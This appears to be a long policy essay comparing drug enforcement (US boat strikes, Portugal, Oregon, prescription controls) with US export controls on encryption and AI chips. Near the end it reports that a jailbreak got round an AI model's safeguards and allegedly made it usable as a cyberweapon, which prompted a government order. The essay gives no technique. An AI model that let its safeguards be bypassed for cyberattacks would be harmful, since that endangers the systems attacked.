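Under the new powers, the armed forces could share intelligence and lend equipment and bases, but Congress told the Pentagon to keep its personnel out of searches and arrests. GAO's *Military Cooperation With Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (1983), testimony from Congress's audit office, describes a policy of cooperating as far as possible while respecting the "historic tradition" of limiting direct military involvement. Coast Guard teams began sailing on Navy ships so they could make the arrests. In 1988 Congress put the Pentagon in charge of detecting drug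 shipments by air and sea, although the Pentagon had objected to a larger role.

For decades afterwards, the Navy tracked suspect boats, the Coast Guard boarded them, and the boats' crews went to court. From 1999, Coast Guard marksmen in helicopters shot out the engines of speedboats that refused to stop. But the legal basis for this division of labour was weak. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2000) found that nobody had ever been prosecuted under the act, that it probably applied only inside the United States, and that compliance was ordinarily a matter of "military self-restraint".

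On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a boat from Venezuela and killed all 11 people aboard. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* reports that two of them had survived the first strike and were trying to climb back onto the boat when a second strike hit. By 30 November 2026 the campaign of boat strikes had killed at least 246 people. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) describes that day's attack as the 73rd the government has disclosed, and notes that another news agency counts 249 dead. The military seldom identifies the people it kills and has released little evidence that the boats carried drugs.

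The strikes have become less frequent. The military carried out 45 in the first six and a half months and 28 in the following eight. It announced none for more than two months in the summer of 2026, then resumed in August.

The administration's legal case depends on calling drug trafficking a war. It told Congress that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict (a war between a state and an organised armed group) with cartels it has designated as terrorist organisations. In a war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, whereas police may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life. If the boats' crews are criminal suspects rather than enemy fighters, nearly all the strikes are unlawful.

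In a March 2026 report, the Pentagon conceded that Congress had not authorised the boat strikes, according to JURIST's *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US* (2026). The Pentagon relied instead on the president's power to respond to an attack on the United States. According to a Justice Department opinion reported by The Intercept (2025), the strikes are lawful and the personnel are immune from prosecution. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, defenders of the strikes argue that traffickers intend to harm Americans by addicting them, or at least know that some users will die.

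The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, rejected the armed-conflict argument in October 2025. He considers drug trafficking a matter for law enforcement, and he found no sign that anyone on the boats had posed an imminent threat to life (UN News' *US strikes in Caribbean and Pacific breach international law* (2025)). According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, the strikes would be illegal even if the laws of war applied. The critics have the better argument, because selling a harmful product to willing buyers is very different from an armed attack.

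No court has yet decided whether the strikes are legal. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) describes two lawsuits. In January 2026 the families of two Trinidadian men killed in an October 2025 strike sued for wrongful death in Massachusetts. In November Ecuadorian fishermen sued in Pittsburgh, alleging that two armed drones from an American vessel had hit their boat in March and severely burned two of the 17 crew. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband. American judges are often reluctant to review military decisions, so either case could end without a ruling on legality.

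Criminal trials could have tested the government's evidence, but by March 2026 the United States had sent the rescued survivors back to South America without prosecuting any of them. Congress has not stopped the campaign, and in October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end it. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues that Congress could still end it through the annual defence bill (*Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, 2026).

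General Francis Donovan, the commander in charge of the strikes, told senators in March 2026 that "the boat strikes aren't the answer" and were "probably not the most effective tool", according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Says Drug Boat Strikes "Aren't the Answer"* (2026). His forces struck another boat the same day. He wanted a wider campaign against the cartels' whole supply chain, and by September he was refusing to rule out strikes on land (Raw Story's *Top Trump general refuses to rule out escalation* (2026)). He treated disappointing results as a reason to do more, much as the agency model predicts.

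The Philadelphia Inquirer's *67 boat strikes. 221 dead. The cocaine hasn’t slowed, officials report* (2026) describes an internal DEA assessment, which found that the American strikes had disrupted routes at first and raised cocaine prices and violence. Prices then fell back as traffickers switched to larger boats, coastal waters and aircraft. A DEA official added that investigators were withdrawing informants from the field in case the strikes killed them. The Pentagon replied that the pressure is not ineffective just because traffickers adapt.

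President Trump has repeatedly claimed that the strikes cut seaborne drug shipments by 97 per cent or more. PolitiFact rated the claim false (Ramirez Uribe 2026, *Is President Donald Trump right that drugs entering the US by sea*). One agency's air and marine seizures had fallen by 98 per cent between July and November 2025, but that does not show that shipments fell. Seizures by the Coast Guard, which does most of the drug interdiction at sea, had risen sharply.

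The Coast Guard also continued to board boats in the waters where the military was bombing them, so the government was already using a workable alternative to killing smugglers. The Coast Guard seized more than 225,000 pounds (about 102 tonnes) of cocaine in the eastern Pacific between August 2025 and June 2026, according to U.S. Southern Command's *U.S. Coast Guard’s Operation Pacific Viper Hits Milestone* (2026). Boarding a boat preserves the cocaine as evidence and gives investigators a crew to question.

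### Portugal since 2001

In the late 1990s about 1 per cent of Portugal's population used heroin, and the country had one of the worst HIV epidemics among drug users in Western Europe. A law that took effect in July 2001 made it an administrative offence rather than a crime to possess up to ten days' supply of any drug for personal use. The limits include one gram of heroin, two of cocaine and 25 of herbal cannabis.

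Police still confiscate the drugs and send the person to a local "dissuasion commission" of three people with legal, health or social-work backgrounds. The commission can impose a fine, refer the person to treatment or suspend the case. It usually suspends the case if the person is not dependent on drugs. Selling drugs is still a crime.

In a 2010 study of Portugal's reform, Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens found that recorded drug crimes fell from about 14,000 in 2000 to around 5,500 a year. The share of prisoners held for drug offences fell from 44 per cent in 1999 to 21 per cent in 2008. The law directly explains the drop in recorded crimes but not the drop in the share of prisoners, because Portugal had rarely imprisoned people merely for possession. Hannah Laqueur pointed out in 2015 that fewer people were going to prison for trafficking, although the penalties for it had not changed.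 She suggested that police and judges had generally become more lenient.

In Portugal, new HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs fell from over 1,000 in 2001 to about 40 a year by the mid-2010s. The country also greatly expanded treatment, methadone prescribing and needle exchange over the same period, and these probably did more against HIV than decriminalisation. Supporters of the law reply that people are more willing to visit a clinic if they don't fear arrest. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure separately because the changes happened together.

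Both sides have cited figures selectively. Opponents cite the share of adults who had ever tried an illegal drug, which rose from 7.8 per cent in 2001 to 12 per cent in 2007. Supporters cite past-year use, which hardly changed, from 3.4 to 3.7 per cent. Past-year use is the better guide to the law's effect, because lifetime figures also rise as older people who never tried drugs leave the survey's age range. In 2012 Hughes and Stevens compared two accounts of the reform, one as a resounding success and the other as a disastrous failure, and concluded that both omitted inconvenient evidence.

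Overdose deaths have since risen from their low point to about 80 in 2023, and residents of Porto have complained about people injecting in the street. The overdose death rate is still well below the European Union average. Supporters of the 2001 law blame the deterioration on the government's decision to break up the national drugs agency in 2012 while cutting public spending. The law itself is a less likely cause, since it had been in force for more than a decade before the trend turned.

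The International Narcotics Control Board initially considered decriminalisation inconsistent with the treaties. After visiting Portugal in 2004, it accepted that a country could exempt possession of small quantities from criminal prosecution as long as it remained prohibited. In 2015, with the treaty text still unchanged, the Board's president called the Portuguese approach a model of best practice.

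Portugal has never repealed the reform, but its courts partly reversed it. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that possessing more than ten days' supply was a crime even if all of it was for personal use. Parliament undid most of that ruling in 2023 by making possession of more than that amount only an indication of dealing.

### Oregon's return to criminal penalties

Oregon's voters approved a similar idea, Measure 110, in November 2020 by 58 per cent to 42. Possessing a small amount of heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine had been a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. From February 2021, it could bring only a $100 fine, which people could avoid by calling a hotline for a health screening. The measure also moved cannabis tax revenue into treatment and other services.

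Oregon's policy resembled Portugal's only superficially. In Portugal a user has to deal with a commission, while an Oregonian could ignore the fine and the hotline with no further penalty. State auditors found that only 119 people called the hotline in its first 15 months, at a cost of more than $7,000 a call. Portugal had also begun to expand treatment before it changed the law, whereas most of Oregon's roughly $300 million in new grants reached services more than a year after the state removed penalties.

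Deaths from accidental opioid overdoses in Oregon rose from 280 in 2019 to 956 in 2022. Opponents blamed Measure 110, but fentanyl was replacing heroin in the western states at about the same time. Researchers therefore compared Oregon with combinations of other states that followed similar trends before 2021. Noah Spencer (2023) estimated that the measure caused 182 additional deaths in 2021, while Spruha Joshi and colleagues (2023) found no evidence of any effect.

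Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024) used data from police drug tests to estimate when fentanyl had spread through each state's drug supply. Once they accounted for its arrival in Oregon, the association between Measure 110 and overdose deaths disappeared. Their result is more convincing than Spencer's because it addresses the most obvious alternative cause. But Oregon is only one state, so the study cannot rule out a small effect.

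Voters turned against the measure before this research was complete. People were openly smoking fentanyl in the centre of Portland, and by August 2023 56 per cent of Oregonians wanted to repeal the measure entirely, according to an Emerson College poll. Business leaders threatened to pay for a ballot campaign if legislators did not act. In early 2024 large majorities of both parties in the legislature voted to make possession a crime again from that September.

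The return was only partial. The maximum sentence is now 180 days in jail, about half what it was before 2021, and courts normally start with probation. Counties can also offer people treatment instead of charging them, though not all do. Overdose deaths fell in 2024, but they were also falling across the country, and the decline started before the new penalties.

Oregon's experience supports the voter model, since the public demanded stricter laws when harm became more visible. It also shows a weakness in the model, because voters can respond to harm that the policy did not cause. Oregon's decriminalisation lasted three and a half years, whereas Congress took 24 years to relax the crack sentences of 1986. This fits the view that drug laws are easier to tighten than to relax, although Oregon's voters had been unusually bold in 2020 and may just have returned to the national average.

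### How the licensed trade works

The treaties also require a legal medical trade, which the Astral Codex Ten essay offers as a model for regulating AI chips. In the United States, every company, pharmacy and doctor that handles controlled medicines must register with the DEA, which can suspend or revoke the registration. Buyers and sellers in the supply chain record each transfer of Schedule II drugs, such as morphine, oxycodone and amphetamine, which have an accepted medical use but a high potential for abuse. Prescriptions for these drugs cannot be refilled.

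These records make theft relatively easy to find. If a wholesaler ships 10,000 tablets to a pharmacy that has dispensed 9,000 and has none left, an inspector can tell that 1,000 are missing and that the pharmacy had them last.

The DEA sets an annual production quota for each Schedule I and II substance, based on past sales, stocks, expected medical need and estimates of how much is diverted from the legal trade. It then divides the total among manufacturers. Every state also has a prescription database to which pharmacies report controlled medicines, usually within a day. Doctors can use it to spot a patient who gets the same drug from several prescribers. In a 2018 study of older and disabled patients, Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey found that these databases reduced signs of misuse only in states that required doctors to check them.

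The benefits of legal supply are easy to overlook because they seldom make news. Unlike the fentanyl that dealers sell, the fentanyl that hospitals give patients every day comes in known doses and is given under supervision. The companies that supply it don't use violence against their competitors, and patients can sue the manufacturer if a medicine is contaminated.

### Leaks and shortages

Licensed supply has nevertheless failed catastrophically at least once. American doctors prescribed opioid painkillers far too freely from the 1990s, encouraged by manufacturers' marketing, and many of the pills reached people without prescriptions. Distributors shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nine million hydrocodone pills in two years.

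The quotas did not prevent this, because they largely followed sales. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the DEA had raised the oxycodone quota by more than 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were rising. The DEA also had records of the shipments but was slow to act on them. In 2016, after lobbying by the drug industry, Congress made it harder for the agency to freeze suspicious shipments. A serious leak led to weaker enforcement powers, the opposite of what the critics predict, probably because the sellers were legal companies with influence in Washington.

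Controls on licensed medicines can also send users to illegal drugs. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin changed the pill to make it harder to crush for snorting or injecting. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths then rose fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. The growth in heroin use already under way would not explain why the increase in deaths followed the earlier pattern of pill misuse so closely.

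Patients suffer when supply is too tight. In October 2022 US regulators declared a shortage of Adderall, an amphetamine medicine for attention disorders, and many people blamed the DEA's quotas. The agency replied that manufacturers had sold only about 70 per cent of the amphetamine it had allowed them that year, leaving roughly a billion doses unmade. The total quota was therefore not the main constraint. But each quota belongs to a particular company, so a firm with spare capacity cannot use another's unused allowance until the DEA reassigns it. Hospitals had the same problem in 2018, when production difficulties at Pfizer, then the dominant supplier, left them short of injectable opioids.

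Poor countries have a much worse shortage. A *Lancet* commission estimated in 2017 that the poorest half of the world's population receives about 1 per cent of medical opioids, measured in morphine equivalents. It calculated that $145 million a year would buy enough morphine to cover the shortfall, so cost alone cannot explain it. Many health systems lack trained staff, some doctors are afraid of causing addiction, and strict drug laws make hospitals reluctant to stock morphine.

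India's shortage of medical morphine owed more to its own rules than to the 1961 drug convention, although the treaty's emphasis on preventing diversion to illegal use may have encouraged those rules. In 1985 India adopted a drug law with prison sentences of at least ten years, and hospitals often needed several licences to obtain morphine. By 1997 medical use of the drug had fallen by 97 per cent, though India was one of the world's largest legal exporters of opium. Parliament simplified the licences in 2014. Uganda, a much poorer country bound by the same convention, has allowed specially trained nurses to prescribe morphine since 2004.

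### Police access to prescription records

Prescription databases have extended monitoring from licensed companies to ordinary patients. New York began collecting the names of patients who received Schedule II drugs in the 1970s. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the system in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), partly because the state kept the records secure. Officials used the records to investigate only two patients in the first 20 months.

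Such databases now cover the whole country, and the police want to use them. Oregon's law requires them to get a court order, but the DEA argued that it could obtain the state's records with an administrative subpoena. A federal judge ruled in 2014 that the agency needed a warrant. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2017, largely on procedural grounds. In a New Hampshire case in 2022, another appeals court held that patients have no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records.

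Police can also get prescription records directly from pharmacies. A congressional inquiry led by Senator Ron Wyden reported in 2023 that none of the eight largest American pharmacy companies required a warrant before handing over the records. Police could also use a database meant to help doctors protect patients as evidence against those patients, without any crackdown on the licensed trade.

### Do the treaties cause severity?

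Portugal and the Philippines belong to the same three drug treaties, so the treaties cannot explain why Portugal sends drug users to a commission while police in the Philippines shot them. They also cannot explain when the violence began. The newest treaty dates from 1988, while the Philippine killings began within days of a new president taking office, and the boat strikes began after an order that President Trump reportedly signed in August 2025. This evidence suggests that the treaties allow severe enforcement more than they cause it.

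However, comparing countries that all belong to the treaties cannot show what effects the treaties have on all of them. Portuguese heroin users still buy from illegal dealers, as users in Oregon did between 2021 and 2024. The ban therefore leaves every country with smugglers, whom politicians can attack at any time. Governments might have banned these drugs without the treaties, and many did before 1961. But a state would now have to break its treaty obligations to sell heroin through licensed shops, though not to lengthen prison sentences.

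In the two deadliest campaigns among these cases, neither president waited for a new drug law, and most of the dead came from groups with little political influence, such as poor Filipino men and foreign boat crews. By contrast, Oregon's residents could vote and American drug companies could lobby. This suggests that a government's willingness to use force depends heavily on whether the people affected can resist it through courts or elections. There are exceptions to the pattern. Congress imposed the mandatory minimum sentences of 1986 by ordinary legislation, and Iran and Singapore execute traffickers after trials under their published laws. Harm Reduction International counted at least 615 executions for drug offences worldwide in 2024, most of them in Iran.

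Conclusions about drug bans also depend on which cases are chosen. Bans could appear to lead to killing if a critic cites only the Philippines and the boat strikes, or to be mostly harmless if a defender cites only Portugal and pharmacies. These cases are famous because they are unusual, so they show the range of possible outcomes better than they show how common each outcome is. The Global Drug Policy Index of 2021 made a broader comparison, scoring 30 countries on how closely their policies matched UN recommendations on health and human rights. Norway scored highest, with 74 points out of 100, and Brazil lowest, with 26. Groups that favour reform produced the index, and its countries are not a random sample, but the wide spread in scores is hard to reconcile with the idea that the treaties force governments into one style of enforcement.

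Following one country over time avoids some of these problems, because its history and legal system change less than its policy. Thailand belonged to all three treaties from 2003 to 2025, while its drug policy changed. About 2,800 people were killed in the first three months of its war on drugs in 2003. In 2022 Thailand became the first country in Asia to take cannabis off its list of narcotics, and shops selling the drug opened across Bangkok. Three years later a new government restricted sales to people with prescriptions.

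## The record of controls on encryption and AI chips

US export controls on encryption and AI chips offer more direct evidence about a computing ban than any drug law can. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000, when it largely gave up the controls. It has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022 and has repeatedly widened those controls, though it has also withdrawn or traded away parts of them.

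### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export ordinary software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a 40-bit key in eight days using his institute's computers.

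Americans could use encryption of any strength in the United States. But many companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker export version everywhere.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away an email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated for about three years whether he had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published a book of the program's source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department had already decided in another case that a book of encryption code could be exported freely but a floppy disk containing the same code could not.

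The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in April 1993, naming drug dealers among the criminals who might use encryption to hide their activities. The chip would encrypt phone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority to tap a call could get both halves and listen. Use of the chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted it. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the police access and still encrypt their calls. The government abandoned the plan within a few years.

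The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

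The government relaxed the controls in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control, and it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for police to recover the keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. A January 2000 rule let companies export retail products with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries after one technical review. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

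### Why the encryption controls receded

The free-speech rulings increased the legal risk for the government but did not force it to act. The appeals court withdrew its Bernstein decision to rehear the case, and the new rule came out before the rehearing. Another federal judge had sided with the government in 1996. The rulings also concerned source code, so they cannot explain why officials also freed finished products.

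Commercial demand explains more of the White House's decision to relax the encryption controls in September 1999. Online shops and banks needed encryption that customers could trust, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. By the time of the decision, more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

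Foreign supply made the controls look pointless as well as costly. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A customer who was denied an American program could buy a similar one elsewhere, so American companies lost sales without any benefit to the police.

Some government powers lasted. A 1994 law required phone companies to build networks that police could tap, and regulators extended that duty to broadband providers in 2005. Congress also let the main export-control statute lapse in 1994. Presidents then kept the rules in force almost continuously until 2018 by declaring a national emergency and renewing it each year. The emergency power outlasted any emergency, although officials used it to maintain existing trade rules and eventually to relax the ones on encryption.

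### Chip rules from 2022 to January 2025

Anyone can copy encryption software at almost no cost, but only a few firms can make advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most American export controls, issued its first AI-chip rules on 7 October 2022. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* says the rules were meant to deny China chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernise its armed forces. Exporters needed a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips.

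Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, soon sold China new chips that stayed under the data-exchange limit. In October 2023 BIS replaced that limit with one on performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. It also required advance notice before companies exported some weaker chips, and extended the licensing rules to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from going through third parties. BIS said it wanted to "close loopholes". Governments had widened drug laws in much the same way to catch new synthetic drugs. But the 2023 rules also made some sales easier by creating temporary licences for companies based in less sensitive countries.

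In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and to more chipmaking equipment. It also claimed authority over more foreign-made products, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). On the same day it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which means American suppliers generally need a licence to deal with them. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) gives the purpose as further impairing China's ability to make advanced chips, a broader aim than denying it American ones.

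BIS issued two more rules in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. One, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required companies that manufacture and package chips to check their customers more carefully. Chips made by TSMC, the largest such manufacturer, had recently turned up in a processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

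The other was the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains its three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country could import up to the computing power of 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, with extra allowances for companies that met strict security conditions. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

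CSIS linked the rule to fears that chips were reaching China through third countries, which fits the critics' argument that leaks lead to wider powers. The rule would also have tightened without any amendment, because an allowance of about 50,000 H100s amounts to only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips, and each new generation would have reduced the number further. CSIS estimated that American export rules had grown by "the better part of a thousand pages" in the 30 months to early 2025.

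### Withdrawals and bargains

The diffusion rule never took effect in practice. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported Nvidia's complaint that the rule would control technology already found in gaming computers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule because it "stifled American innovation".

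The administration then used chip controls to bargain. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August it was granting licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales.

In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company, because listed companies had been using new foreign affiliates to get around them. Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* reported that the change could affect thousands of firms. In November, after the rule had been in force for six weeks, the United States suspended it for a year in exchange for China's suspension of new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The United States has since extended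 the suspension.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. BIS implemented this in January 2026 by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply, have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, check who the buyers were, and guard against unauthorised remote use. The change therefore loosened the ban but increased monitoring.

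A 25 per cent tariff on these chips gave the government a share of the proceeds. The government therefore gained from granting exceptions to a ban, unlike police, who gain from enforcing one through forfeiture. But China discouraged its companies from buying the H200, and by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling it there.

### Diversion and prosecutions

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At about $25,000 each, the price CSIS's figures imply for an H100, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 older chips, so smuggling on that scale could matter a great deal if enough of the chips ended up in one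 place. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether enforcement is improving.

Other figures come from officials who want stronger powers. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored an anti-smuggling bill, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That implies a total of more than $800 million.

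Prosecutions have grown larger. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle "billions of dollars' worth" of AI chips to China (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). One was a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. The charges are allegations, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) treats them as the decisive trigger for a committee vote on chip tracking later that month.

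The maximum criminal penalty has been 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation since 2018. Companies can pay far more in settlements. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in 2025 to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

Rounds's bill, which the Senate has passed, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their tips. An informant in a case as large as Cadence's might receive $14 million to $42 million. The reward would encourage employees to report smuggling, though it could lead some to report innocent transactions. The bill requires BIS to investigate any credible report within 60 days.

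### Rented chips and chip tracking

Chinese companies can also rent time on American chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. BIS acted against this on 16 November 2026 with a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give companies from China or other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such a customer.

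The threshold equals the full computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of maximum speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the diffusion rule treated as the frontier. The new rule therefore covers customers who rent far too little computing power to train a frontier model. BIS may have set the limit low to stop companies from splitting their work among several data centres, though the rule already adds together centres that share a workload.

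Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception. The rule that set these requirements formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights.

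BIS may not have had the authority to do all this. It used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and it had supported a bill to change the law. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate did not. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether the statute supports every part of the new rule. The episode is good evidence for the agency model of escalation, since officials took a power they had recently asked Congress to grant. However, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so an agency's wish to expand cannot be the whole explanation.

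Congress has generally wanted stricter chip controls than the White House. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require licences for powerful chips, ban exports of the most powerful ones to certain countries, and let Congress block individual licences. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, opposed it (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). A later version, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban the sale of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months.

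The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips are still where they should be. The version that passed its committee 42 to 0 in March 2026 did not require location tracking or a remote off switch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that would accept "periodic on-site audits" instead, and objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they knew was coming.

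The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could comply (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software for locating chips.

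On 3 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach the AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts to the annual defence bill, making them likely to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a third measure, on chipmaking equipment, will be included with them. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia's lobbying and White House support had kept a similar measure out. Commercial pressure can therefore hold back chip controls, as it did encryption controls, but its influence depends on the company's standing. Nvidia's standing fell sharply in November after a scandal involving its chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy.

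### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government enforced export controls on an AI model for the first time. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released one underlying model in two forms on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

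The order followed a report by Amazon researchers describing a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Sacks, who had left the White House, said that the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the product. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government gave it no written evidence to the contrary.

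Commerce let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models and faster reports of misuse. These commitments are voluntary and may well be sensible, but they increased the government's oversight of the company even though Commerce withdrew the order. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

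The government acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. This time the government used one to shut down a product used mainly by the public, without notice or a hearing. This is the closest parallel in the chip record to the critics' third premise.

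The order's legality is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who queries a model receives an answer but not the model itself, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible on its face, at least for the weights and perhaps for some dangerous outputs. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed on 23 June also argued that the model and its answers count as informational material. Their argument partly resembles Bernstein's, but Commerce withdrew the order a week after the filing.

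Foreign supply limited what the order could achieve. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and advertised it as free of borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) calls this a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model long before, so the order can only have influenced the timing and the advertising. The paper's point about trust is stronger, since foreign customers now know that Washington can cut off an American model overnight.

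R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. On that view, AI models resemble encryption more than chips do, because people can copy models and other countries produce them, while chips still come from a few factories. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that even chips are a lasting chokepoint, because the Chinese company DeepSeek built a competitive model with more efficient methods. But a congressional committee concluded that DeepSeek had also used restricted Nvidia chips, so smuggling may have contributed as much to its success as better algorithms did.

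### Scores on the four measures

The table applies the same four measures of escalation to both records.

| Measure | Encryption, 1991 to 2000 | AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | down, after decades of strict control | up, despite the repeal of the diffusion rule |
| Penalties and force | little change | same maximum penalties, larger prosecutions |
| Monitoring | mixed: Clipper failed, but phone networks became easier to tap | up: customer checks, monthly reports and probably chip tracking |
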